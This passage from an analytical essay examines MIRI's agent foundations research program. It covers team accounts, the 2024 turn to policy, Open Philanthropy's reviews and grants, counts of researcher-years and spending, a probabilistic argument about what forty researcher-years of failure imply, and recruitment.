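The others were less negative. Jeremy Gillen said he had learned more in his months on the team than in any other part of his life, and he found the secrecy basically reasonable. He agreed that they had failed to solve any part of alignment, and he thought poor communication with Soares had roughly halved their speed. Barnett's view was in between, and Hebbar was still working on an idea he credited to Soares's mentoring.

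In one example Gillen gave, he wanted to design a simple agent that could refine its picture of the world without changing what its goal meant. He gave it a network of linked probabilities so that it could replace one part with something more detailed and keep the same goal. Barnett noticed that this agent couldn't plan to gather evidence. Fixing this required the agent to model its own future planning, which led the team to the problems behind Vingean reflection and logical induction, though they hadn't set out to study either. Gillen says none of this was new to the field, but it suggests that MIRI's older problems didn't come only from its preference for formal logic.

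Bird Concept and colleagues also published a reply from Soares. He recalled being reluctant to give much personal attention when Hebbar asked for his help, and said they had settled for an arrangement neither of them much liked. Soares also addressed Kwa's wish for concrete experiments, saying that if he saw a way to solve alignment with experiments on a small language model, he would be doing them himself.

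Kwa didn't think the team would have done better without Soares, since learning how he thought was the point of the project. But the results of six beginners with a part-time mentor can't show how far the most talented theorists might get. They are better evidence of how hard it is to teach newcomers this way of working.

### The leaders turn to policy

By then Yudkowsky had made his pessimism public, writing in late 2021 that the situation looked "incredibly grim" and that he didn't see a way out through hard work alone. In April 2022 he published a mock announcement that MIRI's new strategy was to help humanity die with dignity, which left some readers unsure how serious he was. MIRI's considered position in those years was that people understood far too little about aligning smarter-than-human AI, and that nobody, including MIRI, had made much progress compared with what was needed. It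 said that both giving up and piling up hopeful assumptions would be mistakes. Meanwhile it supported agent foundations and what remained of the 2017 program on a smaller scale.

Malo Bourgon, MIRI's new chief executive, announced the change of strategy in January 2024. MIRI would put policy first, aiming for an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI. Public communication would support the policy work, and research would probably rank below both. He wrote that MIRI had less hope than before of anyone finding a technical solution in time, and somewhat more hope of persuading governments. He still thought policy was very unlikely to work, but every other plan he knew of seemed even less likely to work.

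A note to the announcement records that one person at MIRI disagreed. The dissenter accepted a push for regulation in the short term but thought that over the longer run MIRI was better at research than at persuasion. This person wanted MIRI to do more experimental work and use its experience in agent foundations to develop theory that regulators could apply, for example in safety standards. The dissenter also expected technical arguments aimed at government scientists and AI companies to achieve more than philosophical ones aimed at the public.

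In January MIRI still planned to expand its research staff. By the end of June the agent foundations team was leaving, while MIRI's new Technical Governance Team was already advising the United Nations and the US government on AI policy. A reader commenting on *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* (2024) had at first thought dropping the team was a serious mistake and drafted an open letter against it. After talking to the researchers, the reader decided the researchers would be better off raising their own money and setting their own agenda than staying at an institute that had little hope for their work.

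### Three reasons for the change

MIRI shifted away from technical research because progress was slow, its leaders expected advanced AI sooner, and they had become more hopeful about policy. Only the slow progress bears on what theorists can achieve.

The forecasts changed because of other people's work. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, language models that OpenAI released in 2022 and 2023, were more capable than some at MIRI had expected, and those people came to think that somebody could build a dangerous AI with few or no further breakthroughs. In a fall 2023 poll that most of MIRI's researchers answered, the median forecast for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, was nine years.

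The hope in policy came from the public's reaction. In March 2023 Yudkowsky called in *TIME* for an indefinite worldwide ban on large new training runs, and his article was the magazine's most-read page for a week. The heads of several leading AI companies signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Bourgon attended a US Senate forum where the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened by asking the guests how likely they thought doomsday was. After that year, an institute with limited money could reasonably move some of it to policy even if its mathematicians were doing well.

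Slow research mattered too, as the order of events shows. Soares gave up on the private program almost two years before ChatGPT came out, and Yudkowsky's bleak remarks of 2021 also came before it, so neither GPT-4 nor the politicians could have started the pessimism. But Soares was judging the pace against a deadline he already thought was close, and the program he had given up on wasn't agent foundations.

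The agent foundations team closed only after all three changes, so its closure is poor evidence that the theorists had reached their limit. The researchers knew the mathematics at least as well as Yudkowsky and Soares did, and they chose to continue working on it.

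## How did outside experts judge the work?

The theorists and MIRI's leaders disagreed about whether agent foundations was worth continuing, but all of them had spent years on it. Open Philanthropy made the most thorough outside evaluation in 2016, when it was deciding how much to give MIRI. Its staff found the research unusually hard to assess because it doesn't belong to any one academic field, so few people clearly had the background to judge it.

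MIRI sent Open Philanthropy five results from the previous 18 months that it considered particularly noteworthy, four about logical uncertainty and one about systems that reason about themselves. Open Philanthropy had four technical advisors, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, and two of them read each of the four written papers. It also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Daniel Dewey spent about 100 hours studying the agenda, mainly to understand how it was supposed to make AI safer. Finally, the advisors and grant-makers met for a day to compare their impressions.

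They concluded that MIRI had made fairly limited progress and, more tentatively, that its agenda was less likely to reduce the risks from AI than other research they might fund. Reviewers generally found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". The main exception was Fallenstein and Kumar's theorem prover. The advisors judged the total output they had reviewed comparable to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without supervision. They thought a supervised student would have produced substantially more.

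Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 for one year. It had considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more full-time researchers. It made a grant at all because it was unsure of its own assessment, credited MIRI with describing the alignment problem early, and hoped MIRI would bring more technical people into the field. These reasons had little to do with MIRI's theorems.

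### How hard were the results to get?

For *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), Open Philanthropy asked outside reviewers how long somebody else would need to get comparable results. Their answers varied enormously.

The theorem prover's reviewer, a professor or student, guessed that about 20 people in the world could start such a project immediately, because it takes a rare mix of mathematical logic and programming skill. The reviewer thought the work would take someone with that background well under a year. The reviewer called the result an important milestone but noted that Fallenstein and Kumar hadn't yet tried it on any software that updates itself.

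*Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, by Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor, fared much worse. It considers a forecaster who must learn which methods to trust from a list of prediction methods, even though the outcomes arrive later and later. The paper gives an algorithm that eventually predicts as well as the best possible method, provided that method is on the list. One reviewer thought any competent graduate student could derive the main results "in a day or two". Another estimated that an expert would need a couple of weeks, plus a month or two to write a correct argument, and found gaps in the proofs. Taylor later posted clarifications, and MIRI added them to the paper.

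Reviewers of *Inductive Coherence* doubted that it set the right requirements. They also complained that the algorithm was hopelessly slow and that nobody could tell how close its current probabilities were to their final values. One advisor expected to learn more by studying a real system, such as the Go program AlphaGo. If AlphaGo can win from the position one move ahead, it should also rate the present position as winnable. The advisor thought it would be easy to prove stronger theorems about this kind of coherence than MIRI had proved about mathematical statements.

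The outside reviewers estimated how long the work would take someone already "working on these questions", which leaves out the time needed to find the question. Soares later said the proof in the paper on delays had taken less than a week. He was impressed instead by Garrabrant's discovery that the simplest way to respect logical relations between statements conflicts with the simplest way to learn statistical patterns in them. The history of logical induction supports him. Once Garrabrant had the right requirement, he and Taylor needed only a day to prove that a suitable market exists, so that proof might also have looked easy by the reviewers' measure.

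One advisor disliked *Inductive Coherence* but thought the difficulty of reconciling it with MIRI's other notion of good reasoning was perhaps more interesting, and could imagine that difficulty leading somewhere. MIRI (2016) reported that the two criticized papers had led directly to logical induction, so it was more confident than the reviewers that the papers were steps in the right direction.

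The advisors' doubts about relevance are harder to answer this way. One advisor called the theorem prover the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, but expected that advanced AI would rely mainly on rules of thumb and so would never face the obstacle Fallenstein and Kumar were working on. An advisor could therefore admire the researchers' skill and still see little reason to fund more of the work.

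### What the sample left out

The graduate-student comparison covers only the work under review, which wasn't a fair sample of what MIRI could do. Open Philanthropy had asked MIRI to favor newer staff, because it wanted to know what one more hire would contribute. It also wanted to avoid older papers that Christiano might have helped write, since he was one of its advisors. The 2014 FairBot paper, for example, was too old and partly his work.

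Logical induction got no outside review. MIRI hadn't written it up and had asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential, so only Dewey and Christiano assessed it, after hearing a presentation. MIRI considered it more impressive than its older work.

Soares also thought the grain of truth paper had a better chance of impressing outsiders than the papers under review. He said that if he had been trying to look impressive, he might have chosen it and Critch's work on proofs of limited length. MIRI had submitted the grain of truth paper, but Open Philanthropy left it out because it didn't meet other criteria. MIRI had few alternatives, since by Soares's count it had released only ten papers on its technical agendas between January 2015 and March 2016.

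These choices don't excuse the weaknesses reviewers found in the papers they read. But the sample shows little about how far MIRI's best theorists could get, because it was weighted toward recent hires and included no outside opinion on those theorists' best result.

### A prediction that reviewers would be unimpressed

Before the reviews began, MIRI predicted that the reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for, whether or not it had made substantial progress. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*, published the odds he had given for the outside reviewers' opinions:

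| Paper | Bad | Middling | Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| Online learning with delays | 35% | 57% | 8% |
| Kosoy's draft on optimal predictors | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| Fallenstein and Kumar's theorem prover | 25% | 65% | 10% |

He was more hopeful that the advisors would see progress on MIRI's own agenda, and gave a 50% chance that they would rate the theorem prover good on that count. But he gave a 55% chance that they would rate it bad on its importance for reducing AI risk. He was right that most outsiders would be unimpressed, but he had given the paper they liked best only a 10% chance. He had also said he would be quite surprised if anyone found serious technical flaws, but one reviewer reported several.

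A reviewer's lack of enthusiasm is little evidence against a paper if the reviewer would be unimpressed either way. Suppose Soares's 20% for *Inductive Coherence* is the chance of a good review if the paper was real progress, and the chance is 5% if it wasn't. A bad or middling review then has a probability of 80% in the first case and 95% in the second, so it lowers the odds of real progress by only about a sixth. A good review would quadruple them. On these partly invented numbers, Open Philanthropy should have given far more weight to praise than to criticism.

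That argument depends on MIRI being right about why the reviewers would be unimpressed. MIRI announced its prediction beforehand, so it didn't make up the excuse afterward, but a group that had made little progress would have had just as much reason to make the same prediction.

The reviewers did misunderstand some things. One asked why the paper on delays didn't use a standard method that gives more weight to forecasters with better records. Soares replied that the paper contains an example designed to defeat that method. In it, a single coin toss determines a long run of answers, and by the end of the run the method gives a probability near 1 that the next answer will be the same. He had predicted that people would suggest simplifications from ordinary online learning that don't work for MIRI's problem.

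But Soares agreed with much of the criticism. He found neither of the two criticized papers particularly compelling on its own, and he accepted nearly all of the review that said a student could do the work in a day or two. Dewey also thought the reviewers had generally described the papers thoughtfully and accurately. The reviewers' low opinion therefore deserves more weight than MIRI's prediction would suggest, at least as a judgment of those papers.

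### Gregory Lewis loses a bet

Soares continued the argument in public that autumn with Gregory Lewis, a critic of MIRI within effective altruism. The movement is devoted to finding the best ways to do good. Lewis could accept funding research of doubtful relevance because the field needed a variety of approaches, but he was more worried that the research might not be very good. He also thought the graduate-student comparison was unfair because of how Open Philanthropy had selected the papers.

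Lewis didn't believe the reviewers had simply failed to understand. Dewey and Christiano had both worked with MIRI before, and Dewey had put in his 100 hours. If even they weren't convinced, Lewis wrote, blaming a lack of understanding made MIRI seem more like "a mystical tradition than a research group". He wanted conventional signs of success, such as good papers and the respect of other researchers.

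Soares took much of the blame for the failure to convince Dewey. When Dewey asked which disasters each problem would help prevent, Soares had tried to answer, although MIRI mostly didn't choose problems that way. Partway through, Dewey wrote down what he had understood, and Soares said he was surprised by how many of the ideas he thought he had explained hadn't come across. He also told Lewis that a cautious donor would be right to wait for clearer results.

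Lewis then bet $1,000 at even odds with Carl Shulman, who researches risks from advanced AI, that Open Philanthropy's next review of MIRI's research wouldn't be more favorable. The winner would choose a charity to receive the money. Lewis lost, and Shulman chose MIRI.

In 2017, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, renewing its support sooner than it had expected. The main reason was a very positive review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher who was interested in AI safety and generally regarded as outstanding in the field. Open Philanthropy hadn't previously found anyone with comparable credentials who was as excited about MIRI's work. It had also made more grants in AI safety by then, so it worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like a special endorsement. According to MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017), the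 grant was meant to cover about half the institute's budget and depended on other donors supplying the rest.

The new grant was two and a half times as large per year, but Open Philanthropy's opinion of the research changed much less. Most of its advisors' arguments still left it skeptical, though it now thought there was a much stronger case that the work had a "nontrivial chance" of proving extremely valuable. Lewis reasonably took his loss as a sign that MIRI was doing better than he had supposed, but one enthusiastic expert hadn't won over the others. The significance of the praise also depends on how many equally qualified people had read the result and were unimpressed, since anyone who asks enough experts will eventually find one who admires the work.

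The later grants are even weaker evidence about the theorems. MIRI (2019) explained that a committee of Open Philanthropy staff and outside advisors now set the amount by averaging its members' votes. Open Philanthropy gave $2,652,500 over two years from 2019 and another $7,703,750 in 2020. Both times it said it saw the basic pros and cons much as before. The four grants totaled about $14.6 million, but Open Philanthropy never said the skepticism of 2016 had been a mistake.

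### Dewey's odds

Dewey published his own assessment in 2017, before the larger grant. He assumed that research on highly reliable agent design had reached a high level of maturity, and estimated the chance that it would significantly help people build aligned AI around the time advanced AI became possible. His estimate was about 20% if researchers had done little other work on alignment, and about 10% after allowing for other work.

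Dewey had found no case in which a complete set of axioms for ideal reasoning had helped anyone design an AI system or fix a problem in one. AIXI and Solomonoff's predictor were the closest thing to a test. Two accomplished machine learning researchers had told him AIXI was a useful source of inspiration, but MIRI was hoping for much more. He also suspected that any approximation fast enough to run would lose the properties that made the ideal attractive.

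A reader suggested a partial precedent. Programmers whose software has many processes sharing the same data can use temporal logic, a formal language for requirements such as "any process that asks for a resource eventually gets it". It helps them avoid a type of mistake that is otherwise very easy to make, even though it doesn't describe the whole program. A theory of agents might be useful in the same limited way.

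Dewey was also discouraged that so few AI researchers had become strong advocates of the work, since he would expect some of them to recognize good basic science. He knew that a lack of advocates could be misleading. He thought MIRI's decision theory was a significant advance in philosophy, although few professional philosophers had taken it up, and he attributed some of AI researchers' indifference to MIRI's distance from academia. But researchers at Berkeley had taken up other topics that MIRI promoted, including corrigibility and learning human values, so AI researchers evidently weren't ignoring everything MIRI proposed.

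The drop from 20% to 10% came mostly from an alternative based on Christiano's ideas, in which engineers would train an AI to reason in ways that people demonstrated or approved of. The system could then reach a very harmful decision only through steps that people endorsed. It wouldn't need to imitate human judgment perfectly, because even a vague understanding of people is enough to know that they don't want to be killed. If the lack of a deeper theory caused problems, Dewey expected at least some of them to appear in earlier, weaker systems, where researchers could notice them.

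Another reader objected that Christiano's approach might look better only because it was newer and fewer people had tried to find fault with it. Christiano replied that his proposals were also more concrete, which made them easier to criticize.

Dewey still wanted somebody to fund MIRI's theorists, because he saw value in a 10% chance that their work would be very helpful and thought few other people would do it. He trusted MIRI's researchers enough that their optimism raised his own estimate. He thought the institute was about the right size, and was ambivalent about funding it to do more research of this kind.

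### What happened to the forecasts

Dewey's 10% was conditional on the theory reaching maturity. It hasn't, so nobody can check his figure directly. But he said a large part of his hope for the theory came from the possibility that advanced AI wouldn't look much like the machine learning of 2017. As of late 2026, the most capable AI systems are still large neural networks. The advisors had strongly agreed in 2016 that MIRI's work was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning, the training of such networks, led to transformative AI within 20 years.

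Some invented numbers show how far Dewey's estimate might fall. Suppose he had thought advanced AI was equally likely to resemble the systems of 2017 or not, and had given the theory a 5% chance of helping if it did and 35% if it didn't. That averages to his original 20%. Now that advanced AI has turned out to resemble those systems, he would say 5%, or between 2% and 3% if other alignment research halved the estimate as before. The drop would reflect the theory's usefulness and not the difficulty of proving its theorems, which doesn't depend on the kind of AI companies built.

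AI development has only partly followed the alternative Dewey preferred. Companies train their models on human examples and ratings, but they also teach models to reason by rewarding correct final answers. This gives up part of the protection he was counting on, because a model can reach a correct answer through steps that no person would have approved.

Soares's forecasts have had mixed results too. He agreed with the advisors that, by default, people wouldn't have a principled understanding of how the first smarter-than-human systems reasoned. Unlike them, he expected such systems to be very hard to align without that understanding, and he thought basic research could change which kind of AI came first more easily than they believed. MIRI tried to bring about such a change through its private program, which largely failed. Researchers still disagree about whether they can align a smarter-than-human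 system whose reasoning they don't understand.

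## How much work was actually done?

About four people worked on agent foundations at MIRI in a typical year, and between 2013 and 2024 they put in roughly 40 researcher-years. This is a much smaller effort than readers might expect from MIRI's age and budget, because the institute had almost no research staff for its first decade, and most of its money arrived after 2017 and went to other work.

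### Counting the researchers

Garrabrant divides MIRI's agent foundations research into three eras: Yudkowsky's from 2001 to 2013, Fallenstein's from 2014 to 2016, and his own from 2017. He says nearly all the people changed from each era to the next.

MIRI had few people in the first era. In 2010 it paid wages only to its executives, according to ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, which collects the institute's tax filings. At the start of 2014 it had several open problems and some partial results, but only one full-time technical researcher, according to MIRI's *2014 review* (2015).

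Fallenstein and Soares joined in April 2014. Four more joined in 2015: Patrick LaVictoire in March, Taylor in August, Critch in September and Garrabrant in December. By then Soares had moved from research to running the institute, which left six researchers, according to MIRI's *2015 in review* (2016).

In 2016 the team gave part of its time to a new agenda on aligning systems built with machine learning. Taylor led it, and Ryan Carey joined in September to help. The researchers also did less research than they had planned, because they spent so long writing up results and proposals. MIRI's *2016 in review* (2017) records that Soares considered this one of the year's main mistakes. Judging by what MIRI published, the new agenda took up little of its effort, and an outside reviewer concluded in *2018 AI safety literature review and charity* that most of the work was still agent foundations.

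Most of the third group arrived in 2017, when MIRI hired Demski, Eisenstat and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen. The researchers on the machine learning agenda left that year for other projects, on good terms, according to MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018). Fallenstein was still on the payroll in 2024, but had helped to start the private program. Garrabrant seems to have been the only full-time agent foundations researcher of 2016 who continued into the next era, and he had been on staff for barely a year. There was some continuity among the new hires, because Demski and Benson-Tilsen had already worked for MIRI as paid part-time associates.

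In late 2021 Garrabrant named the same three people as colleagues he had practiced working with, which suggests a stable group of four. The table's figures are based on the assumption that the group stayed at four from 2018 until it left MIRI in June 2024. For earlier years, people are counted from the month they joined, where MIRI gave one. The 2024 figure is below two because Demski lost much of his research time that spring to discussions about closing the team.

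| Year | Spending ($ million) | Agent foundations (researcher-years) | Other research | Operations and outreach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 0.70 | 1 | Strategy and forecasting | Interviews with experts |
| 2014 | 0.95 | 2.5 | 15 strategy analyses | 54 published interviews; local study groups |
| 2015 | 1.65 | 4 | A forecasting project, AI Impacts | New director; larger office |
| 2016 | 1.76 | 4 | About 2 people on machine learning | Month-long series of talks and workshops |
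| 2017 | 2.12 | 3 | About 6, as the private program began | Summer trials for engineers |
| 2018 | 3.66 | 4 | About 8, mainly on the private program | Eight recruiting workshops; another new office |
| 2019 | 6.05 | 4 | About 12, mainly on the private program | Eight more workshops |
| 2020 | 7.72 | 4 | About 16, until the private program failed | Moving staff during the pandemic |
| 2021 | 6.81 | 4 | Attempts to rescue or replace the private program | Little fundraising |
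| 2022 | 5.33 | 4 | The same, plus Soares's small team | General administration |
| 2023 | 6.88 | 4 | Several separate projects | Turn to policy and communications |
| 2024 | 6.51 | 1.5 | Technical governance | Communications |

The agent foundations column adds up to 40. If Garrabrant's group had three or five people for most of its existence, the total would change by about six.

The count leaves out everyone who wasn't on the full-time staff. In 2013 MIRI had one full-time researcher but released ten technical reports, seven of them short and written just after a December workshop. From 2015 it paid associates at other institutions, including Kosoy and Armstrong, for substantial amounts of their time. Garrabrant and Demski also did much of the early work on logical induction before MIRI employed either of them full time. Including people like these might bring the total to 50 or 60 researcher-years.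 The nine interns MIRI hosted in 2018 stayed for about two and a half months each, which comes to less than two researcher-years altogether.

Garrabrant estimated in 2021 that an average of about four researchers had worked on agent foundations at any one time over the previous decade. He counted only those visible enough for outsiders to draw conclusions from their lack of progress. That also comes to about 40 researcher-years, though it excludes the program's later years.

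Counting MIRI's researchers on every program gives a larger number. MIRI (2019) told donors that its research staff would reach 20 in February 2020, up from 11 at the end of 2017. On those figures, the whole research staff had put in about 70 researcher-years by the end of 2020, and perhaps 100 by the time the agent foundations team left. One sympathetic observer wrote after the closure that it is hard for about ten people to do groundbreaking research reliably in about ten years, and the agent foundations team was less than half that size.

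### More money than researchers

MIRI spent $1.65 million in 2015. For 2020 it expected to spend slightly more than $7.4 million, and its tax filing reports $7.7 million. MIRI says it spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2023. From 2013 to 2024 it spent about $50 million, including about $43 million after 2017, when agent foundations was no longer the main program.

From 2018 to 2021, MIRI paid the Haskell developer Edward Kmett a total of about $1.65 million, as much as the entire institute spent in 2015. Kmett worked on programming languages and helped with the more engineering-heavy projects. In 2018 alone, MIRI also spent about $300,000 to secure and fit out its new office. Dividing each year's spending in proportion to the research staff suggests that agent foundations cost roughly $15 million in total, though the estimate for the years after 2020 is little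 better than a guess.

MIRI was well funded for a small nonprofit, as people often say. ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research* gives a comparable figure of $8.2 million in 2024 for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. But sums like these don't pay for many theorists. In 2016 MIRI told Open Philanthropy that $3 million to $4 million a year would cover nine core researchers, four to eight supporting ones, and the staff to run the organization.

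A large university mathematics department might have 50 professors who spend half their time on research. Even without counting postdoctoral researchers and doctoral students, that is 25 researcher-years annually, enough to match the total for the whole agent foundations program in under 20 months. The comparison favors the department in one respect, because its professors work on dozens of unrelated subjects and no university would assign them all to one.

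Lack of money may explain why MIRI had one researcher in 2013, but not why the agent foundations team was no bigger in 2021 than in 2018. MIRI took in $25.6 million in 2021 and ended the year with net assets of $29.6 million, more than four years' spending. It hadn't run a formal fundraiser since 2019. In late 2018, MIRI told applicants that it was hiring for agent foundations "at a much slower pace" than for its engineering work. By 2022 it had 32 employees, according to Intellispect's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, so only about one in eight worked on agent foundations. Its leaders either preferred to spend the money elsewhere or couldn't find enough people they wanted to hire.

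### Wentworth and Garrabrant on half a decade

John Wentworth, an independent researcher, argued in late 2021 that MIRI's slow progress was not strong evidence that the field is hard, because for most of its history MIRI's main aim had not been to find a general theory of agency. He admired the work and called some of it brilliant.

Wentworth wanted a theory that would cover a bacterium such as *E. coli* as well as a person, and he judged MIRI's output by that test. Yudkowsky's early essays were mostly about how people can think better. The proof-based agents were convenient examples to learn from, and nobody would expect them to describe a bacterium. The logical induction criterion would probably apply to one, but would add little to what older theorems already show. *Embedded Agency* came closest, but Garrabrant had begun with the problems MIRI was already studying and looked for what they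 had in common, rather than starting from all the things in the world that behave like agents.

Wentworth thought this had led MIRI to focus on self-reference, meaning agents that reason about themselves or about others like them. When he worked directly on the general theory, he found the problems quite tractable and expected fairly fast progress.

Garrabrant replied that all three eras had aimed at agency in general. He thought the topics reflected what each leader found easiest to think about. Fallenstein could make a lot of progress with formal proof, and someone with other skills would start with other topics. Garrabrant also suspected that self-reference matters more to agency than Wentworth allowed.

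Garrabrant said Wentworth should take MIRI's lack of progress at least as seriously as if MIRI had spent half as long on Wentworth's own program. A decade of work by four people would then count as five years, or 20 researcher-years. He added that this wasn't a large reason for pessimism, because four people is so few. He thought Wentworth's goal might well get much more attention in the next decade than in the last, even after adjusting for the quality of the researchers.

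Wentworth seems to have accepted most of this. Their main remaining disagreement was about the order in which to tackle the problems. Wentworth expected that people could understand the agency of a bacterium without fully understanding a human being's, but not the other way round. He therefore thought self-reference would become much easier once somebody had worked out the simpler cases. If he was right, MIRI spent years on an advanced part of the theory before anyone had worked out the basic parts, and its difficulties there are little evidence of how hard the basic parts are.

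In the five years since then, Wentworth and Lorell have found their conditions for translating concepts between two models, which is real progress on a question that MIRI left open in 2014. They haven't produced the general theory. Wentworth never promised it within two years, but his program has also been slower than a reader of that exchange might have hoped, and it has had even fewer people than MIRI's.

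### What can 40 years of failure rule out?

Nobody knows how many researcher-years a theory of agency would take. Suppose somebody believes the answer lies between 10 and 100,000 but has no idea of the order of magnitude. They might give a 25% probability to each of the ranges 10 to 100, 100 to 1,000, 1,000 to 10,000, and 10,000 to 100,000. This is a log-uniform distribution with a median of 1,000.

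Now suppose people have worked for n researcher-years without success. That rules out every answer below n. The share of the original probability that disappears is

log₁₀(n / 10) / 4

because there are four factors of ten between 10 and 100,000. For n = 40 this is about 0.60 / 4, or 15%. The new median is halfway between 40 and 100,000 on a logarithmic scale, which is the square root of 40 × 100,000, or 2,000.

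The table does the same for other values of n, and for a more optimistic person who first believed the answer was between 10 and 1,000.

| Researcher-years without success | What this might represent | Ruled out, if 10 to 100,000 | New median | Ruled out, if 10 to 1,000 | New median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Garrabrant's discounted figure | 7.5% | 1,400 | 15% | 140 |
| 40 | MIRI's full-time agent foundations staff | 15% | 2,000 | 30% | 200 |
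| 100 | All MIRI's researchers, on every program | 25% | 3,200 | 50% | 320 |
| 200 | Twice as many, to allow for outsiders | 32.5% | 4,500 | 65% | 450 |

MIRI's record changes very little for the person with the wide range. They began with a 50% chance that the theory would take more than 1,000 researcher-years, and after 40 researcher-years of failure they should raise that to 59%. They should give another 40 researcher-years about a 9% chance of success, compared with 15% for the first 40.

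The optimist has more to explain, because their median estimate has risen from 100 researcher-years to 200. If they count all of MIRI's researchers, they have ruled out half of what they originally thought possible. But a third person, who was already sure the theory would take at least 100 researcher-years, learns nothing from 40 without success. Much of the argument over whether MIRI's record is damning depends on what people originally expected of four researchers. Efforts on other famous mathematical problems can help narrow the range of expectations.

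The calculation also treats success as all or nothing, but Garrabrant and a handful of others solved a large part of the logical uncertainty problem in under three years. Anyone who expected every part of the theory to take thousands of researcher-years should have been surprised by that and become a bit more hopeful about the rest.

### Why the total can mislead

A total of researcher-years counts every year equally, but turnover is one reason to doubt that every year is equally valuable. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a newcomer needs two years before they can contribute something new. Four people who each stay for ten years and twenty people who each stay for two years both put in 40 researcher-years, but 32 of the first group's years are productive and none of the second group's are.

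Some of MIRI's researchers stayed only briefly, while others stayed for many years. Soares did full-time research for little more than a year before he became director. Taylor stayed for about two years, and Carey for less. *MIRI 2017 Fundraiser and Strategy Update* attributes the institute's being under budget and hiring fewer new staff than planned to high turnover among researchers. Garrabrant stayed for eight and a half years and Demski for about seven. Turnover was therefore a serious problem up to 2017, but it can't account for much of the slow progress after that.

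The newcomers of 2017 also inherited problems without a full account of why their predecessors had chosen them. When Garrabrant began *Embedded Agency*, he tried to work out why someone would care about the problems Fallenstein's group had left. He thinks he recovered the original reasons rather than inventing new ones. The work was useful, but a team that had stayed together would have needed to do less of it.

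Some research also has to happen in a fixed order, as with the problem of trusting a smarter successor. MIRI thought the last big step on it before 2016 was probably Fallenstein's, in late 2012. In 2016 the researchers planned to give the problem less attention because they assumed they needed other tools first. Then logical induction solved several of the outstanding puzzles. MIRI had predicted limited progress on the problem that year, but later rated the progress modest to strong. Ten extra people working on trust in 2014 might have achieved very little, because the tool they needed didn't exist. MIRI suspected that research on correcting an agent depended on the same tool.

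Another invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose a theory takes 100 researcher-years, and 20 of those go to steps that only one person at a time can usefully work on. The other 80 can be divided among any number of people. A team of four needs 20 + 80/4 = 40 years to finish, a team of 20 needs 24, and even a team of 100 needs nearly 21. The team of four will have spent 160 researcher-years on a problem that takes 100, because three of them had nothing useful to do for half the time. In practice, theorists would spend that time on other work, some of which may turn out to be misdirected.

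If each step in the theory depends on earlier ones, the total of 40 researcher-years overstates how much useful work the team did, and the 11 or 12 calendar years are a better guide to how far it could have got. Hiring a hundred mathematicians in 2014 would then have achieved less than their funders hoped.

MIRI's grades for its own published progress can't show how much difference more people would have made. On the scale Garrabrant used for 2018, where the top score of 5 means sizable progress, work on world models, including logical uncertainty, scored 5 in 2015 and 2016 but only 2 in 2017. Decision theory scored 3 in each of those years, and work on trusting and directing other agents scored 3, 4 and 4. All three scores fell in 2018. About the same number of people worked on agent foundations throughout. Secrecy explains some of the drop, and the researchers may also have used up the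 easier results. MIRI could have tested whether too little work was holding the program back by enlarging the team and seeing whether progress sped up, but it never did so after 2015.

A nonprofit called Resolution is now trying a version of that experiment. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and Timaeus, a group that works on alignment theory, launched it in June 2026 under the name Sequent (Clark 2026, *Import AI 461*). Its new agent foundations team consists of Garrabrant, Demski, Eisenstat, Kaarel Hänni and Jeremy Gillen, who had earlier been on Soares's small team. Gillen says in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* that they plan to hire more experienced researchers soon and junior ones later.

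The whole organization has a grant of $160 million, more than three times what MIRI spent on everything from 2013 to 2024. Resolution's *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says that $52 million of this depends on how hiring goes and how much computing it needs. Part of the money will pay for AI systems, which can now make real progress on the theory. Gillen isn't sure how much they will speed up his team's work. If they speed it up a great deal, the team's size will no longer be a good measure of how much work it does.

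## Did hiring from one community hold the research back?

MIRI could have paid for more theorists than it had, but it looked for them mainly among people who already shared its ideas. That probably slowed the research and left some mistakes uncorrected for longer. But researchers elsewhere have since taken up several of the same questions and haven't solved the main ones either, so narrow hiring can't be the only reason they remain open.

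### How people reached MIRI

In 2012 the institute wanted young recruits because Muehlhauser thought they were more open to radical ideas, less tied to a career and better at inventing new mathematics. He wrote in *Reaching young math/compsci talent* (2012) that one of the best ways to reach them was *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Yudkowsky's very long fan fiction about clear thinking. It had a surprising number of readers in mathematics and computer science departments, and Muehlhauser was looking into the price of printing the opening chapters in Taiwan to hand out in the leading departments. He also expected to spend about $30,000 on SPARC, a summer program on rationality for high school students with exceptional mathematical ability.

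Many later recruits had attended programs that MIRI ran with the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that teaches reasoning techniques and began inside MIRI. Garrabrant was at the first summer fellows program in 2015. By 2019 the program lasted about two weeks and combined CFAR's training, MIRI's view of AI safety and several days of research with MIRI's staff, according to *MIRI Summer Fellows Program applications open* (2019). In 2021 someone guessed that CFAR was 60% a hiring ground for MIRI. Anna Salamon, one of CFAR's leaders, replied that this had been true for the last few years but no longer was.

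MIRI (2018) advised aspiring theorists to join the discussions on LessWrong and a related forum, or to find a local study group. It generally hired people it had met there, on visits or at the summer program. It also ran eight workshops for engineers that year, which by its own count led to one full-time hire, four interns and about ten good prospects.

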